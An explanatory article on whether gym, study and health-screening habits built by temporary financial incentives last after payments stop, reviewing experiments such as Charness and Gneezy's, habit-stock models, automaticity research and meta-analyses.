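# Whether exercise and study habits built by payment persist after the payment stops

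## What counts as a habit that outlasts its payment

A temporary incentive is a payment or prize offered for a behavior for a fixed period. Employers, health insurers, schools and universities use them to get people to visit a gym, give up smoking or study more. They usually work while they last. What people do afterwards is harder to predict, and economists and psychologists have competing explanations for it.

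Exercise and study take time and effort now and bring better health or better grades later. Many people do less of them than they say they want to. Royer, Stehr and Sydnor (2012), in *Incentives, Commitments and Habit Formation in Exercise*, surveyed 1,000 employees at the headquarters of a large American company. Members of the company gym reported exercising about 1.5 days a week less than their own target, and non-members about 2 days less. One common explanation for this gap is present bias, which means giving today's drawbacks and benefits extra weight over all later ones. A person with present bias can sincerely plan to start exercising next week and then put it off again when next week comes.

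A payment can get someone to exercise that day, but it is cheap only if its effect lasts. Royer and colleagues offered some of the employees $10 a visit, for up to three visits a week over four weeks, so nobody could earn more than $120 from visits. Keeping the same offer open all year would cost up to $1,560 per person. Permanent schemes do run into this problem. *Promoting healthy behaviour with financial incentives* (Lipman, de Buisonjé and van der Swaluw, 2026) describes a Dutch health insurer, ASR Vitality, that overhauled its exercise rewards because they had become too expensive, partly because people who were already active used them heavily.

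It therefore matters a great deal whether a month or two of payment is enough, but most programs are not evaluated in a way that would show this. In *What Happens When Payments End?*, Winkler-Schor and Brauer (2024) reviewed incentive programs in health, education and conservation. They concluded that most programs are never evaluated, and that the evaluations that do take place generally measure behavior near the end of the payment period, while participants are still being paid.

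### Three periods and a control group

The standard experiment follows people before, during and after payment, along with a control group that isn't paid for the behavior. Researchers assign people to the groups at random, so the groups should be alike on average at the start, including in ways nobody measured. The control group's behavior then shows what the paid group would have done without the payment.

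Much of the later work on exercise builds on two experiments in *Incentives to Exercise* (Charness and Gneezy, 2009). For the second, the researchers recruited 168 first- and second-year students at the University of California, San Diego, who all had free membership of the campus gym. Every student could earn $175. The control group only had to come to three meetings, where the researchers took measurements such as weight and pulse. A second group also had to visit the gym at least once in the following month, and a third group at least eight times. Because everyone could earn the same sum, having more money could not explain extra gym visits in the third group. The researchers used the gym's entry-card records to count visits in the 12 weeks before that month and the 13 weeks after it.

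The post-payment effect is the difference in exercise or study between the paid group and the control group after payment ends. The retained share is that effect divided by the same difference measured during the payment period.

Suppose everyone starts at 1.0 gym visit a week. The paid group rises to 2.5 visits during payment and drops to 1.3 afterwards, while the control group stays at 1.0 throughout. The effect is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 visits during payment and 1.3 − 1.0 = 0.3 visits afterwards, so the retained share is 0.3/1.5, or 20%.

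Now suppose that the payment ends just as a new term begins, and the controls rise to 1.2 visits without anyone paying them.

| Visits per week | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid group | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Controls, steady | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Controls, rising with the new term | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The paid group's record is unchanged, so a comparison with its own past still shows a gain of 0.3 visits and a retained share of 20%. But 0.2 of those visits would have happened without the payment, so the post-payment effect is 0.1 visits and the retained share is about 7%. If the paid group had fallen to 1.1 visits instead of 1.3, the comparison with the past would show a small lasting gain, even though the payment had left people exercising less than they otherwise would have.

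A rise of that size is ordinary. Dai, Milkman and Riis (2014), in *Temporal Landmarks Motivate Aspirational Behavior*, analyzed the gym records of 11,912 undergraduates and found that the chance of a visit was 47.1% higher at the start of a semester. They allow that students may start with fresh resolve or may get busier as the semester goes on, and the distinction doesn't matter for a payment experiment. Activity can also fall in control groups. In *Effectiveness of behavioural economics‐based financial incentives and social feedback on glycaemic control* (2026), a trial with adults newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes, daily step counts dropped in every group in the three months after the program ended, and the control group had one of the larger drops. Someone who tracked only the paid participants would attribute their whole decline to the end of the payments.

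Charness and Gneezy's San Diego controls, who were not required to visit the gym, went from 0.81 visits a week to 1.10, a rise of 36%. The eight-visit group went from 0.52 to 1.46, a gain of 0.94. If that group would have risen as much as the controls without the incentive, about 0.29 of its gain had nothing to do with the incentive, which leaves 0.65. Researchers often use this method, called difference-in-differences, to account for different starting levels. The plain gap between the groups afterwards is only 1.46 − 1.10 = 0.36, because the eight-visit group happened to start lower. The two calculations would nearly agree in a very large experiment, but with 39 controls and 60 people in the eight-visit group they differ by almost a factor of two, so the exact size of any effect from a small study should be treated with caution.

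The retained share can make a tiny effect look impressive. *Rebates as Incentives* (Homonoff, Willage and Willén, 2020) studied an American university that refunded $75 of the gym fee to students who made 50 visits in six months. Without random assignment, the study compared graduate students, nearly all of whom were eligible for the refund, with undergraduates, most of whom were not. The refund raised attendance by almost 5 visits a semester, and about 2 of those visits remained a year after the university dropped it. The paper puts this at roughly half the effect, which is a high retained share for this field.

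Faked visits have the opposite effect, making the retained share look smaller than it is. Gyms usually record only when people enter, so some may swipe a card, collect the money and leave without exercising. These visits inflate the measured effect during payment, then stop when the money does because nobody has a reason to fake them.

### Counting everyone who got the offer

An intention-to-treat analysis of a payment experiment counts everyone offered the money as paid, including people who never earned any. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting randomized trials, gives two conditions for this kind of analysis: it includes all participants, and it keeps them all in their randomly assigned groups. People who hardly attended therefore stay in the paid group, even though the payment cannot have built a habit in them.

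People who earn the payment differ from those who don't. *Why intention-to-treat matters* (Ferreira and Tanni, 2026) gives the example of hospital patients, who often switch treatments because they are getting worse. Excluding them leaves a healthier group and makes the treatment look better than it is. With gym payments, the people who fail to qualify are probably the busiest or the least keen, and excluding them leaves a group that can't be fairly compared with a control group that still includes such people.

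In the invented example, suppose 80 of the 100 people offered the payment earn it and average 1.5 visits a week afterwards, while the other 20 average 0.5, as they always did. The whole group still averages 1.3. Comparing only the 80 earners with all the controls, who average a steady 1 visit, gives an effect of 0.5 visits. But if a fifth of the controls are also people who average 0.5 visits, the remaining controls must average 1.125. The true effect on the earners is then 0.375 visits, which the first comparison overstates by a third.

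Real experiments have about this many non-earners. Acland and Levy (2014), in *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*, offered students and staff at Berkeley $100 for eight visits in a month, and 43 of the 54 people in the final paid group earned it. During the payment month, the offer added 1.449 visits a week across everyone who received it, and an estimated 1.787 among those who met the target. Both numbers are legitimate, but an employer deciding whether to make an offer needs the lower one. (Their claim that attendance stayed up afterwards is in serious doubt. *Comment on “Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance”* traces it to misreported estimates and finds that the correct ones do not confirm a habit.)

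Counting only the people who accept an incentive can reverse the ranking of two programs. Winkler-Schor and Brauer describe a 2015 trial by Halpern and colleagues that offered some smokers up to $800 in cash for quitting. Others were offered a deal in which they deposited $150 and could win it back with up to $650 on top. Among those who accepted, 52% of the depositors stayed off cigarettes, compared with 17% of the cash group. But only 14% of the smokers offered the deposit deal accepted it, while 90% of those offered cash did. If nobody who declined had quit, about 7 of every 100 smokers offered the deposit deal would have succeeded, compared with about 15 of every 100 offered cash.

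Dropout is a related but harder problem, because researchers lack outcomes for the people who leave. It biases a comparison most when more people, or different kinds of people, leave one group than another. In San Diego, 12 of the 168 students left after the first meeting, 6 of them from the eight-visit group, and Charness and Gneezy excluded all 12. A rough check suggests that the exclusion changed the result little. If none of the 12 had returned to the gym, the average after payment would fall from 1.46 to about 1.33 visits in the eight-visit group and from 1.10 to about 1.02 among the controls, narrowing the gap from 0.36 to 0.31.

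### How long after

"After payment" can mean the following week or several years later, and the choice affects how much of a habit appears to persist. Royer and colleagues found that, with payment alone, 25% of the increase in exercise remained in the first month after the money stopped, and most of that had gone by the second month.

Measurements taken very soon after payment stops can also understate later attendance. In the San Diego eight-visit group, attendance peaked in the last week of the payment month, as students rushed to meet the target, and fell sharply the week after. Some of them had presumably just moved visits forward, and attendance that week was lower than it was later.

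A program's effects can also look more lasting than they are if tracking stops early. Charness and Gneezy saw no significant decline in gym attendance over the 7 weeks they tracked after payment in their first experiment or the 13 weeks in their second. Both records end with the school year because the researchers' ethics approval did not extend to the next one, so nobody knows whether the new gym-goers came back after the summer.

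Across many trials, the effects of payment appear to fade after it stops. In *Personal financial incentives for changing habitual health-related behaviors*, Mantzari, Vogt and colleagues (2015) pooled 34 trials with 10,585 adults, most of them aimed at smoking or weight. Two to three months after the incentives ended, the odds of meeting the target were still about twice as high in the paid groups as in the control groups. Beyond three months, they found no reliable difference. They warn that few trials measured that late, so they could have missed a modest lasting effect. They also point out that some studies held their "final follow-up" on the day of the last payment, so it could not test persistence.

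The retained share can be high over some follow-ups. *Does a walking intervention work equally in low and high walkable areas?* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 12 randomized trials in which incentives added 607 steps a day while they ran and 514 afterwards. These averages give a retained share of 85%, but that figure is reliable only if both come from the same trials.

### Above, at or below the unpaid level

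Once payment has ended, the paid group can end up in one of three places relative to the controls:

- **Above them.** Some of the effect has survived. This is what one would expect if doing something repeatedly makes it more attractive to do again.
- **Level with them.** The payment bought the behavior for as long as it ran and left nothing behind.
- **Below them.** The payment has done lasting harm, perhaps by crowding out people's own wish to exercise or study.

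Charness and Gneezy set out much the same possibilities as hypotheses, though they worded them as comparisons with the time before the incentive.

People who still exercise more than the controls after payment stops may not have formed a habit in the everyday sense of something done without much thought. Acland and Levy point out that a month at the gym might teach people that they like it more than they expected, or give them friends there. An employer may not care which explanation is right, but they call for different programs. If people had merely underrated the gym, there might be cheaper ways than cash to correct them. Attendance in the San Diego one-visit group rose no more than among the controls, which helps rule out the explanation that people only needed a first visit to get started.

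A group's average can also match the controls' when some members go more often and others go less. Among San Diego students who had rarely used the gym, average visits rose from 0.20 a week to 1.41 after the eight-visit requirement. Among the 11 students with the same requirement who already went regularly, the average fell from 1.90 to 1.71, while regulars in the control group went more often. The difference between the two sets of regulars is at most marginally significant, and 11 people is a very small sample, but the pattern is consistent with payment building a habit in newcomers and slightly weakening it in people who already went.

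The choice of participants can limit which results are possible. Acland and Levy deliberately recruited people who did not exercise regularly, and 48% of their sample had made no gym visits in the months before the experiment. Such a sample is well suited to detecting new habits but poorly suited to detecting harm, because people who never go to the gym cannot go less often.

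## The view that payment builds a lasting habit

People who think payment builds habits usually point out that exercise is unpleasant at first. Gneezy, Kajackaite and Meier (2020), in *Incentive-Based Interventions*, describe newcomers to a gym whose muscles stay sore for days and who see no results yet. After some weeks they feel stronger and begin to enjoy exercising. On this view, payment keeps people exercising through the unpleasant first weeks, and by the time it ends they like exercise enough to continue without pay.

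Economists usually express this idea with a model from *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (Becker and Murphy, 1988). The paper is mostly about cigarettes, alcohol and heroin, but its definition of addiction is broad. A person is potentially addicted to an activity if doing more of it now leads them to do more of it later. The addiction is harmful if having done the activity lowers the person's later well-being or earnings, and beneficial if it raises them. Jogging is one of the paper's examples of a beneficial addiction.

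### The habit stock

The habit stock is the accumulated effect of what someone has done before, and it wears off with disuse. In the basic version of the model it changes like this:

rate of change of S = c − δS

Here S is the stock, c is how much the person exercises now, and δ (delta) is the rate at which the stock wears off.

Having a stock is not enough to produce a habit. Becker and Murphy show that past exercise leads to more exercise now only if

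(σ + 2δ)U_cS > −U_SS

Here σ (sigma) is the rate at which the person discounts the future, and U is the person's well-being, including any effect on earnings. U_cS is how much an extra unit of stock raises the benefit of exercising a bit more today. U_SS is negative because each extra unit of stock is worth less than the last, so −U_SS measures how quickly the value of an extra unit falls as the stock grows. Economists call the condition adjacent complementarity.

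Someone who has exercised for a month enjoys today's session more, which is a reason to go. But they also gain less from getting even more used to exercise, which is a reason to ease off. A habit forms if the first reason is stronger. The second reason is weaker for people who care little about the future, because they give little weight to how used to exercise they will be later. It is also weaker if the effect of past exercise fades quickly, because whatever today's session adds will soon be gone.

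Becker and Murphy assume that people foresee all of this and plan consistently. In that case, people who don't exercise have already considered that it would get easier and decided it still isn't worth it, so the argument for paying them is weak. Supporters of payment therefore need another assumption, such as that people are present-biased or don't realize exercise is habit-forming. Hussam, Rabbani and colleagues (2017) point out in *Habit Formation and Rational Addiction* that people who don't realize this would do too little of it, which could justify a short subsidy.

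### Four paid weeks, worked through

An invented example shows how long a habit stock lasts. The stock is measured in visits per week, and each week it moves 30% of the way toward the current number of visits. Each unit of stock adds 0.4 visits a week, and a payment adds 1 visit a week for four weeks.

Payment adds 1 visit in the first week. The stock then rises by 0.3, which adds another 0.12 visits in the second week, for a total of 1.12 extra visits. The same process raises the extra visits to 1.22 in the third week and 1.30 in the fourth. After the four paid weeks, the stock is 0.91 higher than it would have been without payment, so the first unpaid week has 0.4 × 0.91, or about 0.37, extra visits.

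After that, extra visits fall by 18% each week, because the stock retains 70% of its extra amount and the extra visits it causes add back another 12% (30% of 0.4). Ten weeks after the first unpaid week, about 0.05 extra visits a week remain.

Paying for longer raises the number of extra visits in the first unpaid week but doesn't slow the decline that follows. Eight paid weeks would leave 0.53 extra visits in that first week instead of 0.37. However long the payment ran, the number could not exceed 0.67, and from there it would still fall to 0.05 in about 13 weeks.

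The full model behaves in much the same way when the person's long-run level of exercise is stable. Becker and Murphy find that recent prices then affect current behavior more than distant ones, and a payment acts as a temporary price cut. So the model that economists most often cite for habit formation predicts, in its ordinary form, that the effect of a temporary payment will fade. An experiment that finds a fading effect is therefore consistent with a habit stock, but it doesn't support the idea that a month of payment will permanently change someone's behavior.

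### What would make the change permanent

Strengthening the habit in the example does little to explain a permanent change. If each unit of stock added exactly 1 visit instead of 0.4, the extra visits would never fade, and if it added more than 1, they would grow every week without limit. A believable permanent change requires a threshold, with one stable level of exercise below it and another above it.

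Suppose someone visits the gym 0.2 times a week when their stock is below 1, and twice a week when it is above 1. They start at the low level, and a payment again adds 1 visit a week. If the payment stops after four weeks, their stock has risen from 0.2 to 0.96, and it drifts back to 0.2. If the payment stops after five weeks, their stock has reached 1.03, so they go twice a week without payment, which raises the stock toward 2 and makes the effect permanent.

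But the stock can also fall back below the threshold. If the gym closed for two weeks, this person's stock would drop from 2 to 0.98 and the habit would be gone.

Becker and Murphy use a smoother version of this to explain how a temporary event can cause a permanent addiction. Their examples include soldiers who became addicted under the stress of the Vietnam War, although they acknowledge that most of them stopped after coming home. Their model also implies that few people will consume a highly addictive good in small, steady amounts, because most will move toward consuming either none or a lot. They think cigarettes and cocaine fit this pattern and that alcohol fits it less well. If exercise has a threshold, gym records should show many people who never go, many regulars and few in between. After a payment ends, the paid group's average attendance should level off as some people keep going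 and others quit.

Payment can also produce a lasting change without building a habit, by getting people through the one-time trouble of starting. New gym-goers have to join, find the locker room and learn the machines. Suppose this trouble is as bad as losing $40, and the later benefits of going are worth $60 in total. Someone with present bias who counts later benefits at half their value compares $40 with $30 and puts off joining week after week. A single payment of $15 is enough to get them started. They will then keep going as long as each later visit seems worthwhile by itself.

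The difficulty of making a first visit does not fully explain the results of Charness and Gneezy's San Diego experiment, where one required visit was not enough to raise later attendance. Acland and Levy tried to remove this difficulty from their comparison by paying both groups $25 for a first visit. Neither design accounts for a starting difficulty that takes several weeks to overcome, such as being unfit.

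### Habit as a response to a cue

Psychologists tend to use "habit" in a narrower sense. When someone repeats an action in the same situation, the situation begins to trigger the action, with less and less thought. They call this automaticity. It doesn't require the person to enjoy the activity more than before.

Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2009), in *How are habits formed*, asked 96 volunteers, mostly postgraduate students, to take up a healthy behavior and do it once a day for 84 days after a fixed cue. One example was running for 15 minutes before dinner. The volunteers regularly rated how automatic the behavior felt, on a scale from 0 to 42. For many of them the score rose quickly at first and then leveled off, along the curve

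automaticity = a − b·e^(−kx)

where x is the day, a is the level at which the score settles, b is the distance from the starting score to that level, and k is the speed. The median time to get 95% of the way to the final level was 66 days, and individual times ranged from 18 to 254 days.

Those figures are less reliable than their fame suggests. They come from the 39 people, out of 82 with enough data, whose scores fitted the curve well, and those 39 had done the behavior fairly consistently. The study lasted 84 days, so any longer time is a projection. Exercise took a median of 91 days, compared with 65 for eating and 59 for drinking, but the groups were so small that the difference could be due to chance. Missing a single day did little harm to habit formation.

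Later studies also find that habits form slowly and very unevenly. In *Time to Form a Habit*, Singh, Murphy and colleagues (2024) reviewed 20 studies of health habits and rated most of them as having a high risk of bias. Only four reported how long a habit took to form. In one of these four, on healthy eating, 23% of participants reached the researchers' threshold for a habit. In another, daily stretching took an average of 106 days to become a habit when done in the morning and 154 days when done in the evening.

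A month of paid gym visits looks short by comparison. With Lally and colleagues' median values (a = 35, b = 30, k = 0.042), someone who repeated a behavior daily for four weeks would have an automaticity score of about 26. But gym experiments often require only eight visits in that time. If the number of repetitions is what matters, eight visits would give a score of about 14, and Lally and colleagues did not treat a behavior as a habit if its score settled below 21. This calculation is rough, because the medians don't describe any real person and a gym visit is more involved than drinking a glass of water. But it suggests that any effect remaining after such a short program is probably not automaticity.

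Lally and colleagues paid volunteers £30 for taking part but nothing for doing the behavior, so automaticity can develop without a reward, at least for something people have chosen and want to do. Their study can't show whether it develops as well in people who are mainly there for the money.

Gym records can be used to study habit formation without relying on people's own ratings. *What can machine learning teach us about habit formation* (2023) used over 12 million observations of gym attendance and counted a habit as formed once a person's visits were about as predictable from their circumstances as they would become. Gym habits typically took months to form, while handwashing habits among hospital staff took weeks. Gym-goers whose visits were more predictable also responded less to a program meant to increase attendance. This would be expected if cues were driving their visits, but regulars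 may also have had less room to go more often.

A habit stock wears down gradually with time away from the activity, whereas a cue can disappear overnight, for example when a student gets a new timetable. Most gym payment schemes reward a visit at any hour, which does little to tie the visit to a cue. Some researchers have instead tried paying only for visits at a fixed time.

### Learning, skill and friends

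Attendance can stay up after payment ends for reasons that have little to do with habit in either sense. People may discover that they like the gym or make friends there. They may also get fitter or better at the exercises, which makes each session less unpleasant. In the first few weeks after payment ends, attendance records look the same whether the cause is habit or one of these other reasons.

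Skill and habit are hard to separate even in theory. Becker and Murphy describe the stock as the product of "learning by doing", and the sore newcomer in Gneezy and colleagues' account is largely getting fitter. Still, these causes should lead to different behaviour after a long break, or if someone pays the same people a second time. The table shows the behaviour expected from each cause in its simplest form.

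| Why people keep going | After ten weeks away | If paid again later |
|---|---|---|
| Habit stock | Almost no effect left | Another temporary boost |
| Cue | They resume if the old cue is still there | A stronger link, up to a limit |
| They found they like it | They return at the same rate | Little lasting gain |
| Skill or fitness | Some return, and find it easier than the first time | Some further gain |
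| Friends | They return if their friends do | Little, unless they meet new people |
| Start-up cost already paid | They return at the same rate | Little lasting gain |

In the worked example, if the gym closed for ten weeks as soon as payment stopped, the habit stock would add only about 0.01 visits a week when the gym reopened. Someone who had discovered that they enjoy swimming should easily remember it after ten weeks. Acland and Levy report that their disputed effect largely vanished over the winter break, which would fit a habit stock better than a discovered liking.

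Hussam and colleagues found another way to separate habit from learning. They gave households in rural West Bengal soap dispensers with hidden sensors that recorded every use. Some households received reports on how often they washed their hands, and others received the reports and also earned tickets for household goods by washing daily. The reports raised handwashing by 23% over a dispenser alone, and reports with tickets raised it by more than 70%. The researchers stopped both after four months, and higher rates of washing persisted.

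Learning could also explain that. So the researchers told some households two months in advance that the reports would begin on a certain date. If washing today makes it easier to wash later, people who know this have a reason to start early. Those households washed 39% more than households that weren't expecting reports, and the gap widened as the date approached. Learning about the benefits of soap wouldn't explain this, because the announcement said nothing new about them. The later journal version, by Hussam, Rabbani and colleagues (2022), reaches the same conclusion.

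This is good evidence that people can build up a habit on purpose, but it is not conclusive. Households that expect someone to check on them may wash more just because their members are thinking about handwashing, and that effect would also grow as the date approached. Households that expected their tickets to triple did not wash more in advance. Hussam and colleagues argue that this fits the model too, because tripling the tickets raised washing by only 8% when it happened, so households had little reason to prepare.

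### Paying repeatedly for a yearly health screening

Jones, Molitor and Reif (2024), in *Incentives and Habit Formation in Health Screenings*, tested what happens when people receive more than one temporary incentive. They studied 4,799 employees of the University of Illinois. They offered one group a free health screening on campus in 2016, 2017 and 2018, and a second group the same screening in 2017 and 2018. Each year they made a new random choice of who would be paid for coming. The payments were $100 or $200 in 2016, $125 in 2017 and $75 in 2018.

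Each year's draw was independent of the last, so the researchers could separate the lasting effect of a first payment from that of a second. The table shows how many percentage points each payment added to the share of people who completed a screening.

| Payment | Same year | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group, 2016 | 12.4 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| First group, 2017 | 20.3 | 1.2 | not measured |
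| Second group, 2017 | 27.6 | 8.9 | not measured |

About 36% of the 2016 payment's effect remained after one year and 35% after two. The second group got its first chance of a payment in 2017, and 32% of that effect remained. The first group's second round, also in 2017, brought in many people at the time but had no reliable effect on the following year.

Jones and colleagues estimate that completing the 2016 screening made people 33 percentage points more likely to come in 2018, while completing the 2017 screening added only 6. If screening built up a habit stock that wears off, the 2017 screening should have had the larger effect because it was more recent. Jones and colleagues conclude that the first screening had a one-time effect that lasted. People may have learned how to book and complete a screening, or found that they liked having the results.

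The researchers checked some other explanations. The 2017 screening had a lasting effect on the second group, so it was not simply a bad experience. A mistaken expectation of being paid again also does not explain why people kept coming. Those who drew no payment in 2017 would have learned that year that they were wrong, yet the 2016 payment still raised their attendance in 2018.

The evidence against a habit stock is only suggestive. The difference between 33 and 6 points is large, but both estimates are imprecise, and a gap that size could arise by chance somewhat more than 5% of the time. Only one group had three screenings, so the comparison has not been repeated. Most people also seem more likely to have been getting used to this particular program than discovering what a health screening is like, since about 89% said in a 2016 survey that they had been screened before.

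A yearly screening is also unlikely to reveal the kind of habit that might form at a gym, because a habit stock that lost 30% of its value every week would be gone long before the next appointment. Jones and colleagues report that the effect of incentives on handwashing, which people do every day, shrank over the nine months after the incentives ended, whereas the effect of the first screening payment hardly changed in two years. It makes sense for an employer to pay each newcomer once if the obstacle is a start-up cost, but the employer would need to pay again from time to time to maintain a habit stock that fades.

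## The view that people stop when payment stops

On the simplest view of temporary incentives, paying people to exercise makes gym visits cheaper for a while and changes nothing else, so once the payment stops, attendance should fall to the level of people who were never paid. Similarly, a shop that cuts the price of coffee for a month sells more that month, but most customers go back to buying what they bought before when the old price returns.

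### The shortfall that payment covers

Present bias explains why people might need to be paid to do something they already think is worthwhile. Suppose a gym visit takes 6 units of effort today and brings benefits worth 8 later. Someone who counts later benefits at 0.6 of their value sees them as worth only 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 today. That is 1.2 less than the effort, so the person stays home. A same-day payment of 2 counts in full and more than makes up the difference, so the person goes.

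| Situation | Benefits, as they seem today | Cost, as it seems today | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit today, no payment | 4.8 | 6 | Stay home |
| Visit today, payment of 2 the same day | 6.8 | 6 | Go |
| Visit today, payment of 2 a month later | 6.0 | 6 | Could go either way |
| Visit today, after payments end | 4.8 | 6 | Stay home |
| Planning a visit for next week | 4.8 | 3.6 | Plan to go |

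In the last row, the effort also lies in the future, so it too counts at 0.6 and next week's visit looks worthwhile.

When the payments end, the shortfall of 1.2 returns. For the person to keep going, the paid weeks must have reduced the effort from 6 to below 4.8 or made the visit more enjoyable by more than 1.2. An increase in the later benefits would have to exceed 2, because the person discounts them. Finding a class they enjoy would therefore do more to keep this person going than learning that exercise is somewhat healthier than they thought.

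The shortfall differs from person to person. If a paid month reduced the effort required by 0.5 for everyone, only people whose shortfall was below 0.5 would keep going. Everyone would have built up some habit stock, but most would still stop.

*Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) estimated present bias among members of a gym in a large Midwestern city. The 1,248 participants forecast how often they would attend at different payments per visit. The researchers then gave some of them randomly chosen payments and recorded attendance for four weeks. On average, members counted later benefits at 0.55 of their value. The estimated long-run benefit of a visit was $9.66, of which present bias led members to ignore $4.39. Members were partly aware of this bias, behaving as if they expected to count later benefits at 0.84 of their value. These averages come from one model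 of how people decide, so the exact figures are uncertain. If they are roughly right, the average member needs an incentive worth about $4 at every visit, not just during the first month.

### What happens when a reward stops

Research on animals also suggests that behavior fades without its reward. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food presses less and less once the food stops coming, a decline psychologists call extinction. *Dopamine role in learning and action inference* reproduces data from an experiment that trained animals until they had earned either 120 or 360 rewards. When pressing no longer produced anything, all the animals eventually pressed less, including those that had earned 360 rewards.

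People in a payment program differ from these rats in two ways. They usually know the date of the last payment, so they can stop at once instead of finding out by trial and error. They also still get something from a gym visit after the money stops, such as fitness or company, whereas the rat gets only food from the lever. The price view therefore holds only if these other benefits were too small or too far off to get people to the gym, which is plausible for people who rarely went before the program.

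Extinction doesn't erase what an animal learned. In *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, Bouton (2021) reviews experiments in which an extinguished response came back after time passed, after the animal moved to a different box, or after it got free food. Someone who quits the gym when the payments end might likewise start again more easily than a person who never went. Until they do, their attendance looks the same as that of someone in the control group.

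### Telling a habit from an action with a purpose

Animal researchers use the outcome-devaluation test to separate actions done for their result from actions done out of habit. They make the result worthless and see whether the action continues.

In the standard version, a rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. Away from the lever, researchers then pair the pellets with an injection that makes the rat sick, so that it no longer wants them. Rats in a comparison group get the same pellets and injections on separate days and still like the pellets. All the rats then get the lever back, but pressing it delivers nothing, so they cannot learn from new pellets that pressing is no longer worthwhile. Rats that were pressing to get pellets now press less, while those that were pressing out of habit carry on, even though they would refuse a pellet if offered one.

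Researchers can also let animals eat their fill of the food before the test. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, briefly trained mice pressed less after 45 minutes of free access to the flavor they had been earning than after 45 minutes with a different flavor.

More training generally makes rats more likely to press out of habit, but the pattern of rewards matters too. Bouton reports that about 360 rewards can be enough in some set-ups. In another, rats could earn food only while a tone was playing, and about half the tones brought none. After about 1,054 rewards, their pressing still depended on whether they wanted the food. Pressing became a habit when every tone brought a reward. Even after a habit formed, moving a rat to a different box or giving it an unexpected food could make its pressing depend again on whether it wanted the reward.

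Researchers have struggled to produce habits of this kind in people. An early experiment by Tricomi and colleagues seemed to show that people who trained for three days kept working for a food they no longer wanted, while people who trained for one day did not. Several attempts to repeat the result failed, and *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* describes five failed attempts to induce habits in the laboratory. In one test, participants learned to avoid electric shocks to both wrists. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist to see whether participants still responded to the warning signal for that wrist.

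Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, analyzed 107 students in Málaga who pressed keys to earn pictures of diamonds and gold bars worth real money. Of these, 55 trained for one day and 52 for three. The researchers then announced that one of the two prizes would now reduce the students' earnings. Both groups pressed much less for that prize, and the extra training made no reliable difference. A statistical sorting put 31 of the one-day students and 40 of the three-day students in the group that adjusted most strongly. If the extra training had built habits, a smaller proportion of the three-day students than of the one-day students should have been in that group. The students who adjusted least tended to rate the harmful prize as less unpleasant, so some of them had probably misunderstood the announcement.

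The best evidence against this view comes from a longer experiment outside the laboratory. In *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023) gave people a phone game in which they dug for gold worth real money. They could open the app whenever they liked, at a small cost each time. On the third day for some and the tenth day for others, they received a message that their warehouse was full and any more gold they found that day would be worthless. The researchers' model implies that app openings then fell by about 88% after the short training and by 72% to 77% after the long training. Longer training therefore made people somewhat more likely to carry on, although a separate measure of how much each person adjusted showed no difference between short and long training.

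Even in the experiment that found a habit, most of the behavior stopped when the payments stopped. This supports the price view, but only for tasks that people do for money alone. Ending a gym payment removes only one of the reasons to go. Someone who still goes because they want to be fit is acting for a purpose. To find out whether habit would keep them going, a devaluation test would have to make fitness worthless to them.

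### Reviews of programs that ended

Winkler-Schor and Brauer find that in most programs with a long-term follow-up, participants went back to what they did before. Their review doesn't calculate an average effect. In one very large gym experiment they describe, 24 of 53 programs raised attendance while they ran, and only 4 raised it four weeks later.

Some of the clearest cases for this view come from forest conservation. In Uganda, researchers randomly chose half of 120 villages to be paid for two years to protect forest. Deforestation fell from 9% to 4% during the program and returned to its earlier rate afterwards. In Ecuador, the SocioBosque program reduced deforestation by as much as 76% until the government unexpectedly suspended funding after five years. Deforestation then rose to its level before the program. These are good examples of payment changing behavior only while it lasts,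 because a landowner who protects a forest gives up income every year and may never come to enjoy protecting it. They are weaker evidence about exercise, which people may come to like.

In some of the review's other cases, the effects lasted after payments stopped. Indigenous communities in Ecuador helped design another program, which paid them to keep livestock off ecologically important land. More than two years after payments stopped, under 5% of participants were grazing animals there, compared with about 20% of households in control communities. In Colombia, Costa Rica and Nicaragua, landholders whom a program had paid to plant trees still had more tree cover four to nine years later. The tree result is consistent with the price view, since planted trees remain without anyone replanting them.

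Winkler-Schor and Brauer conclude that programs with lasting effects do more than hand out money, but one of their own examples fits this poorly. In a Swedish experiment with 14,000 people, those who got four weeks of free public transport rode more over the next eight months than those who got two weeks, with no added coaching or messages. The reviewers chose studies to help explain why programs succeed or fail, so their examples don't show how often effects last. They call the evidence "scarce and somewhat inconclusive."

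*Enhancing Weight Loss Programs* (Hondmann, van Vliet and colleagues, 2026) combined 29 studies with 5,793 adults to measure what financial incentives add to weight-loss programs. While payments ran, the incentive groups lost 0.18 standard deviations more weight. This is a small effect, equal to 0.9 kg if individual weight changes had a standard deviation of 5 kg. For the period after payment, the difference was 0.03 standard deviations, which could easily have been due to chance. Only 14 of the studies measured weight after the incentives ended.

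This is not strong support for the price view, because the second figure compares how much weight the groups lost or gained *between* the last paid weigh-in and the final follow-up. Suppose the paid group is 0.9 kg ahead when payment ends, and both groups then regain 1 kg. The paid group is still 0.9 kg ahead, but the figure is zero. If the paid group had lost its whole lead, the figure should have been around −0.18, which is outside the 95% confidence interval of −0.05 to 0.11.

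Taken literally, the result fits better with the difference in weight lasting than with it disappearing. That reading is also uncertain, because the 14 studies with follow-up may have had a different effect during payment from the other 15. Hondmann and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, which arises when studies with disappointing results are less likely to be published. Their analysis shows that the incentives produced no further weight loss after payment stopped, but how much of the earlier loss people kept is unclear.

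Drawing on several meta-analyses, including the one by Mantzari and colleagues, Lipman and colleagues report that the effects of payment on health behavior more broadly also fade by about three months after the last payment, with only sporadic evidence of longer effects. Hondmann and colleagues add that, in several such analyses, behavior returned to its starting level but did not fall below it, as the price view predicts.

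### Paying continuously or paying for a single act

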